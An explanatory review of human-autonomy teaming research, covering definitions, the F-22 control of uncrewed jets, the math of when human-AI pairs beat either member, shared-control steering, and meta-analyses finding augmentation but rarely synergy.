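# Human-autonomy teaming: whether human-machine pairs are more robust than either alone, and how ready they are for use

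## What human-autonomy teaming is and what it claims

In human-autonomy teaming, at least one person and at least one partly self-directed machine depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The machine may be an aircraft, a robot, a vehicle or a computer program. Researchers in human factors, computer science and robotics study such teams, and many call the subject human-AI teaming or human-machine teaming. Proponents hope that a person and a machine will do better together than either would alone, and in particular that they will cope better with errors and surprises.

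In October 2026 the US Air Force announced that the pilot of an F-22 fighter had directed an uncrewed jet, Anduril's YFQ-44A, while both were in the air. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level directives, which software aboard the uncrewed jet interpreted and carried out in real time, flying manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. GA-ASI (2026), which makes a different uncrewed jet, the MQ-20, gave more detail about a similar flight in February. The F-22 sent commands to change waypoints, fly a combat air patrol or engage an airborne threat, and the MQ-20 used its own sensors to make independent decisions while executing them. GA-ASI is describing its own product, so its word "flawless" carries little weight, but it is clear enough that the pilot decides what the uncrewed jet should do and the machine works out how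 to do it.

### What counts as a team

Whether two such aircraft form a team depends on the definition, and the field long lacked an agreed one. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill describes a scattered literature with no common criteria and a mixture of terms. He and three colleagues published a review in 2022 to consolidate it. McNeese, one of those colleagues, lists the criteria in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*: two or more members work interdependently toward a common goal, at least one member is an autonomous agent, and that agent has a unique role and a significant degree of agency. Only 76 empirical studies met these criteria.

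Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, ask for more. Their list has five elements:

- agency, meaning that the machine has both the capability and the authority to choose when and how to act;
- communication between the machine and the person;
- intent, so that the person can learn from this communication what the machine is about to do and why;
- shared mental models, which are matching pictures of the task, of each member's strengths and weaknesses, and of who does what;
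- interdependence, so that neither member can finish the job without the other's part.

The F-22 flights show agency and some communication. Neither Stassis nor GA-ASI describes the uncrewed aircraft notifying the pilot of its next move, so there isn't enough evidence to call the pilot and aircraft a team by the stricter list.

The definitions have critics inside the field. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, object that "autonomy" could mean the person's autonomy, the machine's, or the amount of it in the relationship between them. They also find that O'Neill's review dwells on what the technology can do and neglects the mutual support that makes a group a team. (They credit O'Neill with a five-part definition that matches the list in Lyons and colleagues item for item, which gives some idea of how loosely these definitions circulate.)

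The literature also distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system does a narrow, well-defined task that its designers programmed in advance. Lyons and colleagues give the example of an autopilot, on which the pilot sets heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. An autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations that its designers did not foresee. Lyons and colleagues concede that all these machines are deterministic programs and that the difference depends on the observer. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on AI in military command and control, instead judges autonomy by what a system is free from and what it is free to do. By that test, a spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode is highly autonomous, although its designers wrote the rule beforehand and Lyons and colleagues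 would presumably call it automation.

"Tool" and "teammate" describe a relationship, while "automation" and "autonomy" describe a machine. The committee observes that a soldier relies heavily on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but these have no role of their own and share no understanding of the task. A machine can also be highly autonomous without being a teammate. For example, a warehouse cart that plans its own routes and steers around the staff has no working relationship with them.

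### The dispute over "teammate"

Some computer scientists would stop calling machines "teammates". Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021, in a passage that the National Academies quote, that designers may be unable to deliver the perfect teammate the word implies, and that users may end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", because these names make clear that the machine serves the person's goals and that the person stays in control. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Communications of the ACM, in *Can AI Make the Team?*, that calling a machine a partner anthropomorphises it. He wants people to treat its output as valuable input that they weigh. In his experience, AI has influenced criminal sentencing too much, while doctors have sometimes given its advice too little weight.

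The committee replies that it uses "team" to mean a set of actors whose work is interdependent, which implies nothing about equal abilities, responsibility or authority. Military units have long worked with birds and other animals without regarding them as soldiers. The committee admits that current AI falls substantially short of what a good teammate needs, but it sees value in naming those needs so that designers can try to meet them. Lyons and colleagues argue that people respond to machines socially whether or not the designer intended it. When a machine is both highly autonomous and closely tied to a person's work, they argue, those social habits may make cooperation smoother and spare the person from constantly checking the machine.

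This reply settles the definition but mostly doesn't address Shneiderman's worry about expectations. A pilot who has spent a career with human wingmen will not hear "wingman" as a technical term for interdependence. Checking a machine less is a benefit only if the machine is reliable enough; otherwise it leads to overreliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong. The committee itself proposes measuring an "over-promise rate", the share of relevant situations in which a system falls short of what its users expected. An experiment could test whether the label "teammate" increases that rate, as it should if it raises expectations faster than designers improve performance.

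### In the loop, on the loop, and in a team

Discussions of control over such machines use two phrases, often without defining them. A person is usually said to be *in the loop* when the machine cannot complete an action without that person's approval, and *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. The phrases fit single actions better than whole machines, since one aircraft might steer freely and still need permission to shoot. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target, and the Air Force Materiel Command stressed "the retention of human oversight for weapon release", which could mean either arrangement. The US Department of Defense directive that the National Academies cite is similarly open. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require real-time control.

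Being on the loop is close to what engineers call supervisory control, in which the supervisor sets the goals, monitors the system, and diagnoses and intervenes when something goes wrong. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that treats supervisory control and teaming as the two main approaches to human control of AI. NASA researchers, whose work the National Academies summarise, distinguish teaming by three requirements: the person and the machine communicate in both directions about goals and reasons, the machine shows what it is doing and why (transparency), and the operator can shift tasks between person and machine as the work goes on.

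Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is running low on fuel. Under supervision, the pilot has to notice the gauge and reassign the patrol. In a team, the aircraft would report that it must leave in ten minutes and propose a replacement, and the pilot would accept or change the plan. The person keeps authority in both cases, which the National Academies' committee insists on for ethical and practical reasons, but in a team the person has less to discover unaided. By that measure, the F-22 flights as reported look more like supervision of a capable machine than the teaming the NASA researchers had in mind.

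### The case for teaming

The National Academies base their argument on the weaknesses of both humans and AI systems. AI systems are brittle, meaning they fail in conditions unlike those of their training. They also have limited perception and hidden biases, and they lack a model of cause and effect for predicting events. The committee therefore expected them to remain inadequate on their own in many complex and novel situations "for the foreseeable future". That judgement dates from 2022, so anyone who relies on it now has to check how brittle the particular system is.

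The committee cites thirty years of research showing that people are poor monitors of complex automation. Someone who only watches a machine tends to lose situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. They then take over slowly or badly when the machine fails. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Interacting with the machine can also increase workload, the mental demand on a person at a given time, and manual skills fade with disuse. The committee expects these problems to persist even as the machines improve.

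Other proponents base their case on the strengths of people and machines. Kargarnovin and colleagues credit people with judgement, creativity and social intelligence, and AI with data processing, pattern recognition and freedom from fatigue. O'Neill cites the volume, speed and complexity of modern work as reasons for bringing technology into teams. Lyons and colleagues report that military planners have a further motive, because a force with autonomous machines in theory needs fewer soldiers for the same mission.

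None of this proves that a pair will do well. If the machine fails in a novel situation when the person beside it has stopped paying close attention, their weaknesses add up instead of offsetting each other. The committee writes that researchers assume teams will be more effective than people or AI alone. In its judgement, this assumption will be wrong unless the person can understand and predict the machine's behaviour, trusts the machine to an appropriate degree, makes accurate decisions from its output, and can control it in time.

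### Three claims and their tests

Writers on human-autonomy teaming often conflate several meanings of "better than either alone". The National Academies' summary combines two claims in one sentence, that an effective team "augments human capabilities" and that it "raises performance beyond that of either entity". The hope that a team will cope with surprises is a third claim.

Suppose a person working alone on a task scores *H*, the machine alone scores *M*, and the pair scores *P*, where higher scores are better.

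*Augmentation* means that the pair does better than the person alone (*P* > *H*). An experiment to test this needs people working with the machine and comparable people working without it.

*Synergy* means that the pair does better than both the human and the machine working alone (*P* > max(*H*, *M*)). To test for it, the experimenter must also run the machine by itself. The field's favourite anecdote, in which novice chess players with a program beat master players, does not compare the pairs with the program alone.

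*Robustness* is how little performance falls when a part fails or conditions change. To compare robustness, an experimenter has to score the human alone, the machine alone and the team, both in normal conditions and under the same disturbance, and compare the drops. *Adaptability* is how well a team changes its plan or division of work to meet a situation it was not prepared for. A team can be robust through spare capacity alone, without adapting, so a test of adaptability has to present a situation the team has not prepared for and record how quickly and how well it reorganises.

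Some invented scores show how the claims come apart.

| | Normal conditions | After a sensor fault | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Machine alone | 85 | 40 | 45 |
| Pair | 80 | 55 | 25 |

In normal conditions this pair shows augmentation (80 against 70) but no synergy, because the machine would have scored 85 alone. After the fault there is no augmentation either, since the person does better without the machine, perhaps because the pair kept relying on a bad sensor. If the pair's normal score were 90, it would show synergy, but the drop would grow to 35. A pair that scored 75 both before and after the fault would never show synergy in normal conditions, yet it would be the best choice of the three wherever faults are common. The drop alone can also be misleading, since a pair that always scores 20 has no drop, so a fair report gives both the level and the drop.

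A healthcare review cited by Kargarnovin and colleagues found that AI often improves clinicians' performance, but that "strong complementarity", which corresponds roughly to synergy, is rare. MIT researchers quoted in Communications of the ACM found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

The choice of baseline also matters. An F-22 with an uncrewed wingman should beat a lone F-22 because two aircraft can do more than one, so a fairer comparison would be with an F-22 and a second crewed fighter. Lyons and colleagues describe experiments with this kind of baseline, in which a software agent took one of three roles in a simulated drone crew (pilot, navigator or sensor operator). Crews with the agent performed as well as all-human novice crews, though worse than crews with an expert. But they volunteered less information to one another, and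 a further study with the same simulation found that the software teammates were slower to respond to changes, a difference in adaptability that the equal scores had not shown. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on this aviation research, also reports that teams with synthetic members coordinate worse than all-human teams, especially during unexpected events, and struggle to reorganise when they face a new challenge.

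## How a pair could be more robust than either member

A pair can be more robust than either member in at least four ways. The person and the machine may make mistakes on different cases, so that one has the right answer when the other doesn't. When they disagree, someone may pick the right answer. One may take over when the other fails. The person may change the goal or the plan in a situation nobody prepared for. Each gain depends on a different condition.

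### Errors on different cases

Suppose a person and a machine each get 80 cases out of 100 right. If they miss the same 20, the pair can't score more than 80 by choosing between their answers. If they never miss the same case, at least one of them is right every time, and the pair could in principle score 100. The most the pair can score this way is therefore the share of cases that at least one member gets right.

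*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared how 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. On some photographs, at most one person in six was right while at least four of the five networks were, and on others the pattern was reversed. The researchers then estimated how closely the confidence behind two members' answers moved together, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The figure was about 0.4 for a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks.

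A statistical model then combined the answers. Adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even when the network was the less accurate of the two, provided the members' accuracies were close. AlexNet, the oldest network, sometimes helped less than a second person would have. Steyvers and colleagues advise designers to make a machine adviser accurate and also as independent of human judgement as possible.

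### Picking the right answer

Different errors are useful only if someone sides with the member who is right. The pair's accuracy is then

*P*(pair right) = *P*(both right) + *d* × *P*(exactly one right)

where *d* is the chance of siding with the right member when only one is right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, a preprint, use the same breakdown for yes-or-no decisions. If *d* is 1, the pair reaches its ceiling. If the pair tosses a coin, *d* is 0.5 and the pair scores the average of its two members. To match the better member, *d* must equal the share of one-right cases that the better member wins. The formula applies when the pair keeps any answer that both members gave and never finds one that neither had.

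Two tasks from an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) show how much depends on *d*. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, singles out both tasks. Online workers each labelled 30 items, either identifying the bird in a photograph as one of ten species or judging whether a hotel review was genuine or fake. Separate groups of about 25 people worked with and without an AI. The AI was a mock-up whose prepared answers were right on 22 of the 30 items (73%), although the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate.

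In the bird task, the person alone scored 81%, the machine alone 73%, and the pair 90%. If the person and the machine err independently, both are right on 0.81 × 0.73 = 59.1% of cases, and exactly one is right on 0.81 × 0.27 + 0.19 × 0.73 = 35.7%. If *d* is the share of these split cases that the pair gets right, then 0.591 + 0.357*d* = 0.90, so *d* is about 0.86. The same calculation for the hotel reviews gives about 0.60.

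| | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | *d* implied | *d* needed to match the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The bird pair easily outscored the better of its two members. The review pair beat the person by 14 points but scored below the AI. A participant who accepted every answer from the AI would have had a *d* of 0.69 and scored 73%, so the participants' own judgement lowered their score by four points. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can beat their own unaided score just by always following a more accurate AI, which leaves open why a person should take part at all.

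Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. The two values of *d* fit that idea, but two tasks can't establish it, and the good choices in the bird task depended partly on information that neither member had at the start. The pair scores of 90% and 69% match the groups that were also warned about the kinds of item the AI did badly on, for example that it confused two species of woodpecker 80% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not score significantly better overall than people working alone, and they did worse on the woodpeckers.

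The hotel task shows how much of this information people can leave unused. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, two of five very short ones, and one of five with more than three exclamation marks. Because each review had only two possible answers, a participant who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the ten flagged ones would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

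### What shared errors do to the result

These values of *d* are inferred, not measured, because different people worked alone and with the AI, and nobody recorded what each participant in a pair would have answered unaided. The calculation also assumes that human and AI errors are independent, which is doubtful here because the AI's mistakes clustered on look-alike birds that people presumably find hard too.

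To allow for shared errors, write *e*<sub>H</sub> and *e*<sub>M</sub> for the error rates of the person and the machine, and *ρ* for the correlation between their errors. Guo and colleagues give the share of cases on which both are wrong as

*P*(both wrong) = *e*<sub>H</sub>*e*<sub>M</sub> + *ρ*√(*e*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>H</sub>)*e*<sub>M</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>M</sub>))

With *ρ* at 0 this reduces to independence. The table reworks both tasks for two higher values.

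| Task | *ρ* | Ceiling for the pair | *d* implied | *d* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0 | 95% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Birds | 0.2 | 91% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Birds | 0.4 | 88% | impossible (above 1) | 0.68 |
| Hotel reviews | 0 | 88% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.2 | 83% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.4 | 79% | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Shared errors lower the pair's ceiling and raise the *d* it needs. (The 0.4 that Steyvers and colleagues found describes confidence, so it can't be used directly as *ρ* in this formula.) The review pair falls short of its threshold in every row. In the bird task, once *ρ* passes about 0.28, the pair can't reach 90% however well it chooses. If the errors overlapped that much, participants must have found some right answers that neither member would have given alone. The warnings make this plausible, since someone who learns that the AI confuses two woodpeckers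 can switch to the other one, even if they would have made the same mistake unaided.

### Confidence as a guide

One way to raise *d* is to follow whichever member is more confident. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025). Human experts and three Llama 2 language models each had to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, and both were more often right when they were more confident. When the researchers combined the answers using a formula that weighted each by its confidence, adding a person improved every team of models. Without the confidence ratings, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one.

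This result is encouraging, but a formula made the final choice, and a person who sees the machine's answer may weigh it differently. Llama 2 is also from 2023. The researchers avoided the strongest models available because a much better partner may leave a person little to add, and they accept that the benefit could shrink as models improve.

Confidence can also mislead in a way that neither member could detect alone. Call a member calibrated if, among the cases on which it is 90% sure, it is right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no cases and two calibrated members, A and B:

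- on 45 cases both are 90% sure, they agree, and they are right;
- on 45 cases both are 60% sure and agree, and they are right on 25;
- on 5 cases A is 90% sure and wrong, while B is 60% sure and right;
- on 5 cases B is 90% sure and wrong, while A is 60% sure and right.

Each member is right on 45 of its 50 confident cases and on 30 of its 50 hesitant ones, so each is perfectly calibrated and scores 75. A pair that follows the more confident member picks the wrong answer in all ten disagreements, so its *d* is 0 and it scores 70, worse than either member.

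Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for combining the members' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers will do worse than the *less* accurate member on some task, unless the rule essentially always follows the same member. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to following the more confident member. The one exception is that following a calibrated member is always safe when it is completely certain, so one member could make the main decision while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

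The theorem rules out a worst-case guarantee based on confidence alone, but it doesn't predict that such rules usually fail. According to Peng and colleagues, a pair can overcome this limit if its members' errors are independent, which nobody can assume for a person and an AI, or if there is data on how the two err together.

### When blending is worse than choosing

Steering a vehicle raises a further problem, because the controller can mix two commands as well as choose between them. Many powered wheelchairs that share control with their users do this by taking a weighted average:

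*u*<sub>team</sub> = *K*<sub>H</sub>*u*<sub>H</sub> + *K*<sub>M</sub>*u*<sub>M</sub>, with *K*<sub>H</sub> + *K*<sub>M</sub> = 1

where *u*<sub>H</sub> and *u*<sub>M</sub> are the commands from the person and the machine, and the *K*s are their weights. Suppose there is a pillar straight ahead. The person steers 30 degrees left and the machine 30 degrees right. Either command would avoid the pillar, but with equal weights the wheelchair drives into it. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, identifies this flaw: a weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Better sensors or a more skilful driver would not help, since both members were already right.

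In *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming*, Trautman (2017) derives a requirement for all human-machine teams from such failures. A team should never perform worse than its better member would alone. He wants this to hold however complex the environment, however poor the interface, and however unreliable either member becomes. If the machine breaks down, the pair should still do as well as the person alone.

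In Trautman's remedy, the controller treats the person's joystick movement as evidence about where the person wants to go, rather than as a command to average. It keeps several possible routes open and picks the most probable combination of the person's path, the machine's path and the movements of people nearby. At the pillar, it could detect that left is also safe and go left with the person. Trautman proves that simple averaging is a special case of this method, in which the controller takes the person's input literally and considers only the machine's single best route.

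Trautman extends his criticism to arrangements in which one member has full control at a time, such as autopilots, so that one weight in the formula is 1 and the other 0. This part of the argument is weaker, because a switch always carries out one member's own command. It can't combine two safe paths into one that hits a pillar, unless it flips back and forth during the manoeuvre. A switch fails mainly by giving control to the wrong member, which is again the problem of a low *d*.

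The requirement is also hard to meet. Trautman reports proving that his method meets it under a variety of circumstances, but he treats the general case as open. The theorem of Peng and colleagues covers yes-or-no answers, not steering, but it suggests why a general guarantee is difficult. A controller that uses only each member's confidence cannot always determine which one to follow. Trautman's controller adds a model of how the person, the machine and their surroundings affect one another, so any guarantee depends on how accurate that model remains when conditions change.

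### Taking over when the other member fails

In many systems the machine does most of the work and the person is a backup. If the machine fails on one task in 100 and the person corrects nine out of ten failures, the pair fails on one task in 1,000. To correct a failure, the person must notice it, have time to act and still have the skill, all of which the out-of-the-loop problem makes less likely. The cause of the failure must also leave the person able to cope, unlike fog that blinds both a car's cameras and its driver.

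Needless takeovers can also cause failures. If the person steps in on one in 100 of the tasks the machine was handling correctly, and fails at one in ten of those, that adds almost one more failure per 1,000 tasks and nearly doubles the total.

Airliners are the best-known example of this kind of backup. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, cite a 2013 study in which commercial pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. They estimate that if even one in 10,000 of these situations could have become an accident, there would be airplane accidents every day. The one in 10,000 is their own illustration, and pilots may overestimate how often they resolve such situations. Still, counting the accidents pilots caused gives a poor picture of their value because it leaves out the accidents they prevented. Johnson and Vera add that accidents often happen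 when pilots cannot resolve a problem in working with the automation.

They also give figures for self-driving test cars, which had a safety driver ready to take control. The company with the fewest takeovers reported one every 5,128 miles. As of 2017, the best figure for takeovers that prevented an accident was about one every 50,000 miles. If both numbers describe the same fleet, about nine takeovers in ten were unnecessary. Those cars are long out of date, but the ratio shows how often a cautious backup can intervene needlessly. The companies told their drivers to avoid risk. A needless takeover does little harm on a test drive but could do much more in an aircraft or an operating theatre.

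A backup is most useful when things go wrong. These invented scores show how often things must go wrong before the pair is the better choice.

| | Normal conditions | Under disturbance | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Person alone | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Pair | 92 | 80 | 12 |

In an experiment without disturbances, adding the person would lower the machine's score by three points. If a share *f* of all cases involves a disturbance, the machine averages 95 − 35*f* and the pair averages 92 − 12*f*. The two are equal when *f* is 3/23, or about 13%. The machine has the higher average when disturbances occur in 5% of cases, about 93 to 91, and the pair has the higher average at 20%, about 90 to 88. The pair is more robust than the machine at all of these rates, even where its average is lower. The person alone has the smallest drop but scores below the pair in both columns.

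The break-even point also depends on how much harm errors do. If an error during a disturbance does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the pair becomes the better choice once disturbances exceed about 1.5% of cases. A hospital or an airline might therefore reasonably keep a pair even if the machine alone scores higher on an ordinary accuracy test.

This pair fails Trautman's standard because it scores 92 in normal conditions, where the machine alone would score 95. To meet the standard, the machine would have to work alone until a disturbance began and then bring in the person. That arrangement would score 95 in normal conditions and 80 during a disturbance, but only if something detects the disturbance in time and the person can join in without delay. Accepting a steady loss of three points may be better than relying on such a detector.

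### Changing the goal or the plan

Sometimes the situation changes and neither member's current answer is good anymore. The formula with *d* doesn't apply in these cases, because it covers only a choice between existing answers. Guo and colleagues also exclude from their results any exchange in which the members produce new answers together.

In a thought experiment by Trautman, a person and a robot share control of a vehicle moving through a crowd that is waiting for a lift. Based on what the robot can observe, the best route is to the right. Then a bell rings. The robot cannot interpret it, but the person understands that the lift is coming, which makes left the best route and right the worst. In Trautman's analysis, an averaging controller effectively discards the person's knowledge. His own method can use it, and does so best when the controller accurately models what the person intends.

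As in the example, this kind of gain requires that the person know something relevant that the machine does not, and that the machine be able to accept a change of plan while it is working. A machine that could interpret the bell would need the person less. Designers may still want to leave some decisions to a person, such as which goal to pursue. Johnson and Vera observe that on highly automated airliners the pilots still dictate the flight plan, decide whether an automatic landing is appropriate and talk to air traffic control. Their examples describe what people do in such systems but don't measure how much better the pair adapts as a result, so the evidence for this kind of gain is weaker than for gains from choosing between answers.

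### Managing interdependence

Johnson and Vera argue that teamwork consists largely of managing interdependence, which involves more than each party supplying what the other lacks. They compare it to playing a musical duet. Even if both players know the notes perfectly, they also have to keep time with each other, which a soloist never has to do.

Some interdependence is required, as when one member needs what the other produces or both use the same resource. Other forms are opportunistic, meaning the work can go ahead without them but goes better with them. Examples are a warning, a progress report or a remark about something unexpected. Each form needs a matching ability in the other member, since a warning is useless to a partner that can't receive it. Most of what helps a pair choose well or hand over control in time is opportunistic, so a designer can leave it out and the system will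 still pass an ordinary test.

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on human-agent teams without this support. Twenty-four students played a computer game in which a person and a software agent fetched coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivered them in a set order. Neither player could see the other. The agent never made a mistake in its own task, and it reported only that it had finished a job. The students played four versions with different levels of agent autonomy, ranging from one where they directed every step to one where they gave a single command and the agent did the rest.

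As the agent's autonomy rose, the students found it less demanding to manage but harder to follow and predict. The most autonomous version also had the most coordination failures. The agent blocked the student's way into a room most often in that version. It also accounted for nearly all the times both players carried blocks of the same colour when the team needed only one, and for five of the ten blocks that went astray during the experiment.

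The effect on speed is much less clear. Johnson and colleagues report that for 83% of the students, the most autonomous version was not the fastest. But with four versions, chance would produce 75%, and the differences in average time were not statistically significant. The researchers had deliberately removed almost all communication, so the experiment doesn't show that autonomy itself harms a team. The players duplicated work because neither knew what the other was carrying. A short message from the agent naming the colour it was about to fetch would probably have prevented most of this duplication.

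## Experiments that compare the person, the machine and the pair

Most of what researchers know about synergy comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which highlights the bird and hotel-review tasks. They searched three databases for papers published from January 2020 to June 2023, found 5,126 and kept 74. A paper qualified only if it described an original experiment and reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the pair, with enough detail to work out how widely the scores varied. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many involved several versions of the AI or several measures of success.

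The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The pairs did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with an AI above about 74% of people without one. But the pairs did worse than whichever member was better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, the experiments show augmentation but no synergy. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone said this was the team's most surprising finding, since many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

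The average is a poor guide to how any particular pair will perform, because the results varied widely. After allowing for sampling error, the effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If the effects follow a bell curve, around 42% of comparisons would show synergy. In a direct count of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on a decision task, the pair beat both members in 140, or 44%.

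### Who was better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that could explain this spread. The strongest was which member did better alone.

| | Comparisons | Pair against the better member | Pair against the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
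| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (not significant) | +0.52 |

In both the second and third rows, the AI helped people, and it helped them more when it was the stronger member. The sign changes between the rows because the pair is compared with its better member. When that member is the AI, the pair has to beat the AI, and the help was not enough for that. The rows are therefore not evidence that people make good partners for weak machines and bad partners for strong ones. When the person is the better member, "pair against the better member" and "pair against the person" are the same comparison. The table shows 0.46 and 0.40 for them only because of how the statistical model pools the groups. When the researchers analysed those 121 comparisons separately, both figures were 0.39.

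The result for creation tasks is also hard to interpret. In a decision task, participants choose from a fixed set of options or give a number, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, even though the gain for creation tasks was not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines insight, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which a machine does well. Another possible explanation is that people were usually the stronger member on creation tasks, since the pairs beat the AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52. With only 34 comparisons, it is hard to separate the effect of the kind of task from the effect of the AI's weakness.

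Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, though researchers had spent much of their effort on them. Pairs did worse than their better member alone by about the same amount whether the AI explained its answers (−0.25) or not (−0.21). The loss was smaller when the AI showed how confident it was (−0.12) than when it didn't (−0.29), but the difference could be due to chance.

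Results also seemed to improve over time, from −0.56 in 2020 papers to +0.11 in 2023 papers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that papers from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. Between 2020 and 2022, however, the pairs' lead over people alone changed little (0.64, 0.60, 0.58), while their result against the AI alone went from −0.21 to +0.82. If people had been getting better at using AI, both figures should have risen. The pattern fits better with later experiments using AIs that were weaker relative to their participants.

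### What the experiments left out

In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, so the experiments mostly test advice. An AI that only gives advice has little of the agency that Lyons and colleagues require of a teammate, and the person could usually have finished the job without it.

Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three:

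- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback on particular features, from which the AI produced an assessment. The pair was 93% accurate, against 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI.
- An image classifier estimated how well a person would do on each image, kept the ones on which it was more confident than it expected the person to be, and passed on the rest. The pair scored 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the classifier.
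- An AI wrote a summary of a post and a person edited it. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's own and 5.8 for those that people wrote from scratch.

All three go against the main pattern. In the first two, the AI was stronger than the person, and the pair still beat the AI. In the third, the person was stronger, and the pair did worse than the person alone. In the first two, the AI either gave the final answer or decided who would give it. The average effect for these experiments was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they suggest an experiment worth running but are not conclusive.

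The inclusion rule also excludes some of the most natural uses of a team. If neither member can do a task alone, as when a pilot directs an uncrewed jet through a two-aircraft manoeuvre, there is no solo score to compare with the pair's. The sessions were also short. A reanalysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, found that participants typically worked through 30 cases, and that only 10 of the 74 papers described experiments in which participants were told afterwards which answers had been right.

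The largest gap concerns robustness. In 2023, a referee for *Nature Human Behaviour* wrote that hospitals and courts keep a person beside an algorithm because they worry about "tail performance (e.g., errors in edge cases, robustness)", which a comparison of average scores doesn't capture. The journal published the comments as *Peer Review Information*. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and added a passage accepting that a person who prevents rare but very serious errors may be worth keeping, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. They also recommended measures that weigh errors by how serious they are. They did not recalculate their results that way, so −0.23 still describes average scores, mostly under ordinary conditions.

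*Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study in which Liu and colleagues tested people paired with an AI on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike the AI's training data. A person should be most useful on such examples, but the pairs did not outperform the AI alone.

### The same comparison with generative AI

The 2024 meta-analysis covers few systems of the kind people now use, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using software agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. By 26 October 2026 the agents had included 420 peer-reviewed papers with 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which were in the 2024 meta-analysis.

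| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Pair against the person | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Comparisons behind the second result | 370 | 171 |

Both estimates have the same sign. The loss looks larger in the update, but the two intervals overlap heavily, and the 2026 estimate shrinks to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded. The shortfall remains with generative AI, but it is not clearly worse.

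Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 update tested the AI alone, so the other 397 can test augmentation but not synergy. Researchers who test the AI alone may also choose different tasks from those who don't.

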